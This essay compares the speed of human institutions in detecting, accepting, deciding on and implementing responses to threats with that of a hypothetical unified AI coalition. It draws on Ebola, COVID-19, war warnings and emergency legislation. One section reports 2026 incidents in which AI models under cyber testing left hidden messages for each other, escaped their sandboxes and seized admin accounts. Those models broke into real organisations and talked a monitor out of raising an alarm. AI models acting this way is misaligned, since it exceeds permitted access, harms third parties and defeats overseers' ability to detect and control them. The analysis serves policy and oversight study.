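# Decision Speed: Human Institutions Compared With a Unified Group of AI Systems

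## What decision latency is and why AI speed makes it matter

Decision latency is the time between the first sign of a threat and a response that has taken effect. Any body that must reach agreement before it acts has some, whether it is a parliament passing an emergency law, the UN Security Council authorising a peacekeeping force, a military alliance or a company board. The people inside have to notice the threat, believe it is real, agree on a response and carry it out, and each step takes time.

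Decision latency used to be a question only about human institutions, but now they can also be compared with AI. A unified AI coalition is a set of AI systems that pursue one goal and act on one plan, whether or not they are copies of one model. Such a coalition might complete some of the same steps much faster than people. If its goal conflicted with human interests, the people opposing it could have better resources and arguments and still respond too late.

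### Four stages

Decision latency has four stages. Detection ends when someone in the institution has evidence of a threat. Acceptance ends when the people with power to act treat the threat as real and requiring action. Decision ends when they formally agree on a response. Implementation ends when that response takes effect in the world.

This scheme adapts a simpler one from political science. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, proposes a model that times how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and implement them. The model also accounts for how precise and binding the measures are, because governments can usually agree on a vague appeal sooner than on a firm obligation. The article applies the model to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

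That same outbreak is the best argument for splitting "recognise" into two stages. The World Health Organization (WHO) received official notice of cases in Guinea in March 2014 (Busby, Grépin and Youde, 2016, *Ebola*). Its Director-General declared an international emergency, the only formal alarm the organisation then had, on 8 August, 130 to 160 days later. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts that reviewed the WHO's response, found that experienced staff at headquarters and in the regional office for Africa had sent messages about the outbreak's seriousness, some of them after working in the field. Either the messages never reached senior leaders, or the leaders did not understand what they meant. A three-stage clock would record most of the delay as slow recognition, which suggests that the organisation did not know how serious the outbreak was, even though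 some of its staff did.

The Panel also lists problems with detection in 2014: poor surveillance, unreliable reporting and families who hid cases. Better surveillance would have helped with those, but it would have done little to speed up acceptance of a warning that staff had already sent. The August date is also only the latest possible date for acceptance, because the declaration was a formal decision and the leadership may have accepted the warning earlier.

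A theory of warnings explains why detection can occur without acceptance. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* that a warning can contain, in varying proportions, claims about what is happening, why it matters to the recipient, and what the recipient should do. An official can believe the first kind of claim and reject the others. Detection requires believing only the first, but acceptance also requires believing the second and at least the part of the third that says something must be done.

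Health agencies already set separate time limits for each stage of outbreak response. A system can meet each limit most of the time and still miss at least one in half of all events. Under the 7-1-7 target, agencies aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the responsible authority within one day and respond within another seven. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports how Thailand did on 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials detected 85% of them in time, notified in time for 73% and responded in time to 83%. Only 50% of events met all three limits, close to the 52% that would be expected if each stage failed independently of the others.

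The stage that most often missed its time limit also varied with the type of threat. For dangerous communicable diseases, Thai officials met the notification limit in 95% of events and the response limit in 99%, but the detection limit in only 71%. The 7-1-7 target has no separate limit for accepting a report as true, so any time an official spends doubting one is counted in another stage.

### The arithmetic of delay

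If the stages follow one another, the total delay L is their sum:

L = detection + acceptance + decision + implementation

Many threats grow while institutions deliberate. If a threat doubles every D days, then L days of delay contain L/D doublings, and by the time the response takes effect the threat has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

In an invented example, a threat doubles every 7 days and is detected immediately. Leaders need 20 days to accept that the threat is real, 5 to decide what to do and 10 to implement the decision, so L is 35 days. By then the threat has doubled five times and is 32 times its original size.

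Now suppose a reformer can halve one stage.

| Stage | Days | Growth during the stage | Total growth if this stage takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 20 | 7.2-fold | 12-fold |
| Decision | 5 | 1.6-fold | 25-fold |
| Implementation | 10 | 2.7-fold | 20-fold |

Halving the 5-day decision stage saves two and a half days and leaves 25-fold growth. Even eliminating that stage, so that someone acts the instant the leadership accepts the threat, leaves growth of about 20-fold. No remedy can save more time than the stage it shortens, so the largest possible saving is in the longest stage, which takes 20 days. A law that lets a president act without parliament shortens only the decision stage.

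The formulas have important limits. When institutions overlap their stages, for instance by ordering supplies before the vote to fund them, L is shorter than the sum. Exponential growth also doesn't last, since an epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect. Some threats don't grow at all. If an attack is planned for a certain day, a slow response loses nothing as long as it arrives before then, but may be worthless afterward. The formulas are good for comparing remedies but poor for forecasting how bad a given crisis will get.

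In this example, the effect of a delay depends only on the ratio of decision latency (L) to the threat's doubling time (D). If the threat doubled every 3.5 days instead of every 7, an institution that still took 35 days would face 1,024-fold growth instead of 32-fold. To keep growth to 32-fold, it would have to finish everything in 17.5 days.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect advanced AI to create roughly that situation. They start by imagining that everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War would last some seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy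 would have 20 minutes to choose his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

For MacAskill and Moorhouse, the difficulty is that technology can accelerate while human thought, learning and conversation stay at the same speed. In the growth formula, D shrinks but L does not. If everything sped up equally, this problem would not arise, because people would think, argue and vote ten times faster and the same history would take less time. In a second version of the thought experiment, the century runs at its ordinary pace, but every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

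Fixed schedules slow institutional decisions, as do the limits of the human brain. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the main trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be partly because the agency has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The two kinds of limit deserve separate treatment because legislators can change a notice period in advance if they anticipate the need, but they can't make people read faster.

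The argument for a tenfold acceleration rests on growth in research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the number of AI systems developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because each system became about ten times cheaper to run while the stock of chips for running them grew two and a half times. Once AI systems do as much research as people do, total research effort would start growing at roughly the AI rate. This extends current trends past a point nobody has observed, and more research effort does not translate directly into more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains wherever experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They also grant that AI advisers might help human decision-makers a good deal, but maintain that human brains and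 institutional calendars would still hold them back.

The unevenness of the acceleration matters more than the exact multiple. If growth in the example became three times faster while the institution still took 35 days, the doubling time would fall from 7 days to a little over two, and the institution would face fifteen doublings instead of five.

### Whether people could copy a faster rival

A counterargument is that the side with more resources should be able to keep its advantage, however clever its rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with hostile or alien goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. Christiano calls what both sides seek "flexible influence",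 which includes money, computers, allies and anything else its owner can later use for any purpose. If the assumption holds, and humans with AI systems loyal to them start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

The name and part of the support come from game theory. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Jessica Taylor considers games in which players divide a fixed total and no player's position is special. If an opposing group has a tenth of the players, the other nine tenths can split into nine teams of the same size, each copying the opponents' strategy. By symmetry, all ten teams then expect the same share, so the opponents can expect no more than a tenth of the total, and the majority keeps a share in proportion to its numbers.

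In the proof, the majority has to know the other side's strategy in order to copy it, and copying takes no time because the game has no clock. Each of the majority's nine teams also has to act with as much unity as the opposing team, though the majority as a whole does not need to be united.

Christiano proposed granting the assumption for the sake of argument, without claiming it is true, and went through eleven ways it could fail. The ninth is short-term unity and coordination. AI systems may have goals that are easier to state precisely and bargain over, which may make it easier for them to pool their efforts. Unaligned systems with 1% of the world's resources could then form one highly efficient coalition, while the humans who hold the other 99% fail to form 99 coalitions to match it.

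He thought the problem was manageable. The advantage can be no larger than the efficiency that unity brings. People who want flexible influence can also combine without first agreeing on what it is for. They can divide the proceeds of a joint effort and decide how to use them later, vote on certain uses, or draw lots for control. And a majority does not have to match an efficient minority, because it can stop the minority from acting.

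Sceptics reply that humans may be unable to carry out a good strategy even if one exists, because they would quarrel, follow laws and customs that their rival ignores, and never agree clearly on what they want. Wei Dai added in the comments on the essay that people may fail to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and so be unable to copy it. Some strategies also reward only whoever uses them first. For example, a government that suffers a surprise attack gains little from learning how it worked.

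The sceptics have the stronger argument about copying. Read strictly, the assumption is only that a comparable strategy is available, which doesn't help a group that cannot find it, agree on it and act on it in time. Stopping the minority is a stronger answer, because the majority needs only a response that works, not a grand plan of its own. But it must respond while it still holds most of the resources. Suppose, to extend the invented case, that a hostile coalition starts with 1% of the world's resources and doubles its share every 7 days. It passes half after about 40 days. Institutions that need 35 days to respond would act when the coalition holds 32%, which is late but leaves them with the larger share. If the coalition's share doubles every 3.5 days instead, it passes half on day 20, the same day the people in charge accept that the threat is real.

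## The delay in accepting that a threat is real

In the hypothetical race between a hostile coalition and the institutions opposing it, leaders spent 20 of the 35 days accepting that the threat was real. Real institutions have often taken longer. Historians and official inquiries describe many disasters in which an insider passed on good evidence and little happened for weeks or months.

### Why warnings go unheeded

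In the classic study of Pearl Harbor, published in 1962, Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, showed that American agencies held a good deal of relevant evidence before Japan attacked in December 1941. Nobody at the centre had put it together. Some signals got lost among others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy slowed some, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. In the foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling also warned of a "poverty of expectations", in which planners fix on a few familiar dangers and overlook evidence of unfamiliar ones.

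Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and only secondarily from analysts who miss the data. A better-organised intelligence service could bring scattered evidence together, but in his view it would not cure the problem. He was also pessimistic about the usual remedies, because leaders lack the time for some and others create new problems. Worst-case analysis, for instance, catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Leaders soon stop taking seriously an official devil's advocate who objects to everything.

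Betts also held that analysis and decision interact rather than occur in sequence. A leader's known views affect what analysts look for and how firmly they report it. This is a fair objection to timing acceptance as a separate stage, and it means that dates for the end of acceptance are estimates.

The persuasion theory of Meyer and colleagues focuses on the exchange between the person giving a warning and the person receiving it. *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010) took this approach, and *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019) examines when a warning gets policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and mobilise, and why they accept some warnings while ignoring or disbelieving others. On this view, part of the delay depends on the people giving the warning. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) applied the point to COVID-19, arguing that experts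 who want to be heard need to understand how policymakers work, take some personal risk, and spell out both the consequences they expect and the action they want.

The three accounts suggest different remedies, and a given case may need all of them. Wohlstetter's evidence supports giving someone the authority to see everything, and Meyer's supports finding better advocates. Betts offers reformers little, except perhaps to arrange things so that less depends on what a leader believes.

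### The arithmetic of belief

None of this shows that leaders who doubt a warning are being foolish. Suppose that 1% of periods (weeks, say) contain a real threat. An indicator gives a warning in 90% of the periods that contain a threat, and also in 5% of the periods that don't. That sounds like a good indicator. In 10,000 periods there are 100 real threats, and it catches 90 of them. But there are also 9,900 quiet periods, and it gives a false alarm in 495. Of the 585 warnings, 90 are right:

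P(threat | warning) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

A leader who assumes that the latest warning is wrong is therefore correct about 85% of the time. Making the indicator more sensitive would barely help, because even if it caught every threat, only 17% of its warnings would be right. To make half of the warnings right, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

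Two other changes raise the probability that a warning is correct by much more. One is to add a second, equally accurate indicator whose errors are independent of the first one's. If both give a warning, the probability of a real threat rises to about 77%. In practice, two agencies often rely on the same source, so the second warning adds little information. The other change is a higher starting expectation of a threat. If a fifth of periods contain a threat, a warning from the original indicator alone is right 82% of the time.

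Leaders also learn about the indicator from experience. Suppose a leader believed in the 5% false-alarm rate and then saw three false alarms in ten quiet periods. That record is about 19 times more likely if the true rate is 20% than if it is 5%, and at a 20% rate a warning is right only 4% of the time. Growing doubt about the indicator is then reasonable, but it can be mistaken, because some alarms that look false were real. If a country mobilises after a warning and the enemy calls off the attack, leaders count the warning as a false alarm.

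Some of the delay occurs before the leader hears anything, because the people who give warnings have to decide when to speak and know that their credibility is at stake. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who has to choose between alerting a principal now and waiting for more information. Her choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical model prompted by the WHO's pandemic alerts, an agency that warns repeatedly also has to weigh getting a proper response today against being believed next time.

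A low probability is a poor reason for doing nothing about a threat. If a threat has a 15% chance of being real, a response that would fully prevent the damage is worth making whenever the damage would cost more than about 6.7 times as much as the response. The damage from a war or a pandemic usually would. Leaders can therefore act on a threat without thinking it more likely than not, but many seem to wait until they do, and the wait can be long.

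### Four crises with dates

**Israel, 1973.** Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In the spring of 1973 Israel prepared for an attack that never came, which raised the standing of the head of military intelligence, who had predicted that none would. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan personally warned the prime minister, Golda Meir. Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing in plain view, but intelligence officers explained the Egyptian part as an exercise. Before dawn on 6 October word arrived from a highly placed Egyptian source that war would begin that day. Israel's plans assumed 48 hours' notice for calling up the reserves. Meir approved a large mobilisation by mid-morning, and the attack came at about two in the afternoon. Israel's leaders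 had taken eleven days after Hussein's warning to accept the threat, then around five hours to decide on the mobilisation.

**Ukraine, 2021–22.** American officials concluded in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was preparing a large invasion. In early November the US sent the CIA director to Moscow to warn against it, and the Secretary of State told President Volodymyr Zelensky what American agencies had found. French and German officials saw much of the same intelligence but remained doubtful. The head of the French armed forces said afterwards that his country's services had thought Russia would choose another option because the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous. Memories of the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 added to the doubts. In late January Zelensky was still asking foreign leaders and journalists not to spread panic. Ukraine's parliament approved a state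 of emergency on 23 February, and Russia invaded the next morning.

It is hard to tell from these events when Zelensky himself accepted that the threat was real. He later said that open talk of invasion would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month as money and people left. He may have accepted the warning privately while denying it in public, so the sixteen weeks between the American warning and the emergency are an upper limit on how long Kyiv took to accept it.

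Guinea's health ministry asked the WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières for help on 13 March 2014, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*, and a laboratory in Lyon identified the virus as Ebola eight days later. According to the timeline in WHO (2015), officials in Geneva told reporters on 8 April that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had ever faced. By early May the organisation had 112 experts in West Africa. On 19 May Guinea's health minister told the World Health Assembly that most centres of transmission were coming under control, but within weeks Sierra Leone had reported its first cases. On 27 June the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, received a report calling for more forceful leadership. She took personal charge and raised the outbreak to the highest level on the WHO's internal scale.

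By the WHO's own account, its leader had accepted the threat by the end of June, 96 days after the first published report. The formal declaration came 42 days later, on 8 August, following a meeting prompted by an infected air passenger who reached Lagos on 20 July. *Understanding Ebola* reports that case numbers were doubling every 16 to 30 days that summer, which means they would grow by a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over 42 days. An earlier declaration would not have prevented all of that growth, because a declaration does not itself treat patients and work in the field had already begun.

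The reasons for the long first stage fit the theories well. In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, Honigsbaum (2017) uses internal WHO documents and interviews to argue that officials had come to see Ebola as a neglected tropical disease rather than a model of the dangerous new infection. Earlier outbreaks had been small, and staff expected this one to be too. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel partly attributes the delay to criticism of the WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009. A news article in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, CMAJ, describes the organisation as "smarting" from that criticism. The Panel also blames the lack of an intermediate alert level, which forced officials to choose between saying too little and risking a very public false alarm.

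The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19, on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported to the World Health Assembly in 2021, thought the declaration could have come about a week earlier. It was much more critical of February 2020, calling it a lost month in which many governments that had been warned chose to wait and see.

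Britain confirmed its first cases of Covid-19 at the end of January 2020. The prime minister first chaired the government's emergency committee on the virus on 2 March, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March, and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. If 16 March marks acceptance, the government took about six and a half weeks to accept the threat and another week to decide on a lockdown.

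| Case | First clear warning | Time to acceptance | Acceptance to formal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | 25 September | 11 days | about 5 hours |
| Ukraine's government, 2021–22 | early November | up to 16 weeks | a day or less |
| WHO, Ebola, 2014 | 23 March | 96 days | 42 days |
| UK, COVID-19, 2020 | 31 January | about 45 days | 7 days |

In each case in the table, accepting that the threat was real took longer than deciding what to do about it. But historians remember these cases because they went badly, so the table doesn't show how long acceptance usually takes.

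### What an earlier lockdown might have saved

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, a reduction of almost half, if the lockdown had begun on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March. The inquiry also thought that tighter measures before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

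The figure matches a result that Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic, with care homes treated separately from the wider community, to English data on hospital admissions, deaths and antibodies, and used it to estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each point. When they reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

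Critics of the estimate object that the second run assumes a lockdown on 16 March would have changed behaviour as much as the later one did, though people had seen fewer deaths by then and might have complied less. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that new infections were probably already falling before 23 March, because people had begun staying at home. If so, some of the effect attributed to the lockdown came from voluntary caution. A smaller first wave also leaves more people to infect in the second, so some of the deaths avoided might only have been delayed.

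These are good reasons to distrust the precise number, but weaker reasons to think the delay was harmless. Wood's argument is about the legal order, and the voluntary caution he points to could have started sooner if the government had accepted the danger in February. The claim that acting a week earlier would have halved deaths is also modest, because under the growth formula it assumes only one doubling in seven days, and the virus was spreading faster than that in early March.

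### Warnings that people believed quickly

In the same Ebola epidemic, Nigeria accepted the threat in about three days. The air passenger who brought the virus to Lagos on 20 July 2014 tested positive on 23 July. Nigerian officials set up an emergency centre at once, traced nearly 900 contacts and held the outbreak to 20 cases. The WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October.

Taiwan was as quick to take COVID-19 seriously. Its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to inspect passengers on 31 December 2019, the day the WHO learned of the cluster. The American government also acted early on its reading of Russian plans in 2021, more than three months before the invasion of Ukraine.

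Judging by the arithmetic, Nigeria and Taiwan probably accepted the threat quickly in part because they began with a much higher expectation of trouble than officials in Geneva did in March 2014. Nigeria had watched Ebola spread through its region for four months, and Taiwan had lived through SARS in 2003. Nigeria also had a laboratory result, which is rarely a false alarm. And putting a health inspector on an aircraft wastes little if the warning turns out to be wrong. Quick acceptance seems to need some mixture of these conditions, none of which requires unusually wise leaders. With a new kind of threat, none of them would be present, except perhaps a first response that wastes little if the warning is wrong.

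### AI models that broke into real systems

In 2026 AI companies had to judge warnings about their own models, and the best-documented case is at OpenAI. In its security tests, OpenAI tells models to break into software inside a sealed computing environment, and several models got out of that environment. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 includes enough dates to time each stage.

In mid-May, models in training began leaving notes for one another in a service meant only to supply software packages. By 26 May some of them had used the same service to reach the internet, which the company had tried to prevent. An internal team saw both activities around then, so detection was complete. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test and found the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After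 an outage on 4 July, other responders found that models had taken administrator control of the service. The responders repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The models were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for answers to their test. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, and connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting. Within hours of accepting what they were seeing, staff shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

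In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the June judgement. That judgement looks bad in hindsight, but the test required models to attack software, so strange network traffic was expected at the time and an alert based on it was likely to be false. Wohlstetter's problem was also present. The leaders handling the July outage did not grasp that models were communicating with one another, although colleagues had seen this in May.

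Hugging Face was quicker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff noticed the intrusion in the week after the weekend when most of it took place, and the company published an account on 16 July. It used AI tools to spot the attack and to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than the usual days. It also had an easier judgement to make, because an intruder on a company's production servers is a familiar kind of threat, while a model leaving its own test was not yet one.

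The models took three days to go from renewed internet access to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They split up work and shared stolen passwords, but they were hardly a unified group, since they also got in each other's way and a few refused to take part.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records the first search had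 missed.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic model, fourth case | January | August | September |

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026).

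Anthropic took months to detect the problem, then stopped its security tests the day it found the first suspicious records. Accepting what the evidence meant took longer than that response. In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in a later assessment. The models had explained away plain evidence that the systems were real, and the company said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on their own statements. One of its new automated monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic tried it on the most serious case, concluding from the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at risk. If a model's reasoning can keep a monitor from raising an alarm, faster monitoring won't necessarily bring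 faster acceptance.

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With an indicator like the one in the example, this would mean five or six needless pauses for each real threat, which causes little disruption when a pause only halts a test for an afternoon.

### Reporting deadlines

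California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the government, and New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both periods begin only once the developer knows it has an incident. The deadlines therefore shorten the government's detection stage, but not the weeks in which a company has evidence of an incident and doesn't recognise it or still doubts it.

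In the 2026 cases, the companies took much longer to recognize the events than to disclose them. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its models to Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so six days after it found its first three cases. But OpenAI took 55 days to get from sighting to recognition, and Anthropic took at least six months to find its January case. Replacing California's reporting limit with New York's would save at most 12 days. Some of these events might not have been reportable, because California's definition covers loss of control of a model only when it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

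The government also has to decide whether to take a report seriously. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, Axios reported, about five weeks after the company publicly disclosed what had happened.

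## How long legislatures take to pass laws in a crisis

Once a government accepts that a threat is real, it may need a new law before it can respond. The British Parliament has passed such laws in one day, while an ordinary European Union law takes about two years. The gap is due partly to procedure but more to disagreement.

### The steps of a bill

Someone drafts a bill, and whoever controls the legislature's agenda schedules it. A committee examines the details, the full chamber debates and votes, and in many countries a second chamber then repeats the process. A president or monarch signs the bill, and the law takes effect immediately or on a later date.

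Emergency bills in Britain usually go through all the same steps as other bills, with shorter gaps between them, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009). On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed a steel law in one day. The Chinese owner of British Steel was refusing to buy enough raw materials to keep its blast furnaces running, so ministers recalled Parliament to seek the power to take control of them. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), the official record of debate, shows that MPs met at 11 a.m. and agreed to finish every stage by 2 p.m. All MPs sat as the committee. To save time, the Lords began a general debate at noon, before the bill reached them.

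Two chambers can also overlap their work more formally by considering identical bills at the same time, which saves up to a month. The British government did this in 1972 to take over running Northern Ireland. Its deadline was so tight that ministers could not accept even good amendments.

Drafting is harder to speed up because few people have the skill. Officials can prepare a text before a crisis, though, and AI tools may make the writing faster. Procedure also affects what drafters write. The steel law covers every steel company because a bill covering only British Steel would have needed a slower procedure.

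In the US Senate, a bill can skip committee and go straight to a vote if no senator objects. The European Parliament has an urgent procedure that lets the full chamber vote without a committee report. In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted to reject martial law within three hours of its declaration.

### Why more vetoes slow things down

The political scientist George Tsebelis explains the pace of policy change by counting veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to a decision. A British government with a reliable Commons majority is close to being a single veto player, while an American law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis predicts that large policy changes become harder as veto players grow more numerous, as their preferences move apart and as each becomes more united internally.

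For example, suppose policies lie on a line, with current policy at 2, and each veto player accepts any proposal at least as close to its own ideal as current policy is. A player whose ideal is 5 accepts anything from 2 to 8. A player whose ideal is 3 accepts only 2 to 4, so the two can agree only on policies in that range. Adding a third player at 6 makes no difference, because it accepts everything from 2 to 10. But a player at 1 accepts only 0 to 2, so giving it a veto makes any change impossible.

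A crisis worsens the default outcome, which is what happens without a decision. If a bank run moves the default from 2 to −3, all four players would accept any policy from −3 to 5. A legislature with many veto players can then agree on a large change, as long as they all believe the threat is real. If the player at 1 still expects a default of 2, that player will accept only policies from 0 to 2. The others must then settle for a policy in that range or face the crisis without a law.

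The theory is about how far policy can move, so it predicts speed only if we also assume that a deal takes longer to find when fewer deals are acceptable. American data support that prediction. Hughes and Carlson studied important bills in Congress from 1949 to 2010 in *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*. In their LSE summary of the research, *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (2015), they report that divided government adds roughly 60 days to the time an important bill takes. They counted failed bills as lasting until the end of the two-year session, so part of the 60 days may reflect more bills failing rather than successful bills taking longer.

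A single party with full control can pass laws quickly even without an emergency. Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit news organisation, timed 3,536 laws that Wisconsin passed over 20 years, leaving out only the most routine. They took an average of 164 days from introduction to enactment. About 11% took 48 days or less, but that share rose to 26% in 2011–12, after Republicans won the governorship and both chambers.

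### Ordinary laws

Official figures for the US Congress give the number of bills, votes and laws, but not how many days each law took. The EU publishes these durations. In its ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws completed between 2019 and 2024.

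| EU laws, 2019–24 | Average time from proposal to signature |
|---|---|
| All laws | 20 months |
| All except those under the urgent procedure | 24 months |
| Agreed at first reading | 17 months |
| Agreed at early second reading | 39 months |
| Urgent procedure | 1.7 months |

These figures leave out the time the Commission spends preparing a proposal and the laws that never pass. Parliament and Council negotiators twice agreed on new rules for coordinating social security, and national governments rejected both deals. A law on the number of women on company boards passed after the Council blocked it for ten years.

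The European Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 laws in this period, mostly in response to Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. A law to speed up ammunition production took 78 days from proposal to signature, including two rounds of negotiation with the Council.

The EU can act even faster under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt economic measures in an emergency without the Parliament's approval. The Commission proposed 14 measures under this article from 2020 to 2023, compared with five from 2010 to 2020. Members of the Parliament objected that they had little information about the measures and no say in them.

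### Five laws passed in a crisis

The next table gives two counts of the time taken for each law. One starts with the event that prompted the law and the other starts with the bill. Both end with its signing.

| Law | Event | Bill | Signed | Days from event | Days from bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US authorisation of force, 2001 | 11 September: attacks on New York and Washington | 14 September | 18 September | 7 | 4 |
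| US bank rescue, 2008 | 15 September: collapse of Lehman Brothers | 20 September | 3 October | 18 | 13 |
| US CARES Act, 2020 (COVID-19 relief) | 21 January: first US case announced | 19 March | 27 March | 66 | 8 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 31 January: first UK cases | 19 March | 25 March | 54 | 6 |
| UK steel law, 2025 | 27 March: owner announces plans to close furnaces | 12 April | 12 April | 16 | same day |

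Each law passed less than two weeks after its bill was introduced, but between one week and more than nine weeks after the event that prompted it. The difference is largest for the two COVID-19 laws, which spent only about an eighth of the total time or less in the legislature. Much of the remaining time was due to slow acceptance of the threat in early 2020, so a faster legislature could have saved a few days at most.

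The measured response time also depends on which event it is counted from. In the steel debate, the opposition argued that anyone paying attention had seen the crisis coming for months. The minister replied that the owner's intention to stop buying materials had become clear only in the past few days. By his account, the government responded almost at once rather than months late, as the opposition's account implied.

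A bill's official introduction date can be misleading. Congress passed the bank rescue and the CARES Act by inserting their text into unrelated House bills, one on mental health insurance and the other on a health tax. Official records count from the introduction of those House bills, so the two laws appear to have taken 574 and 428 days and to predate the crises they addressed. The table instead dates the bank rescue from the Treasury's first draft and the CARES Act from the first Senate version.

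The bank rescue was the only one of the five that a chamber voted down. On 29 September the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell about 7% that day. The Senate passed a version with added tax breaks on 1 October, and the House accepted it on 3 October by 263 to 171, so the rejection delayed the bill by only four days. In Tsebelis' terms, the tax breaks moved the proposal closer to what some members wanted, while the fall in share prices made the default outcome look worse.

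The Treasury made its first payments to banks on 28 October, more than three weeks after the rescue became law. By then it had dropped its plan to buy bad assets and was buying shares in the banks instead.

These laws are poor evidence of how quickly a legislature could respond to a disputed threat, because nearly everyone accepted that something was badly wrong by the time the bills appeared. The Senate authorised force by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 to 0. The EU's urgent laws were similar. Most were narrow measures with support from across the political spectrum, and one on funds for Ukrainian refugees passed by 575 votes to 4. The 1.7-month average therefore depends on which laws went through the urgent procedure as well as on the procedure itself.

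Governments also tend to ask legislatures to fast-track a bill when they expect them to agree. A witness told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years in which Parliament had refused such a request. Any list of fast laws leaves out the bills that ministers never introduced because they lacked the votes.

### The EU's AI Act and its amendment

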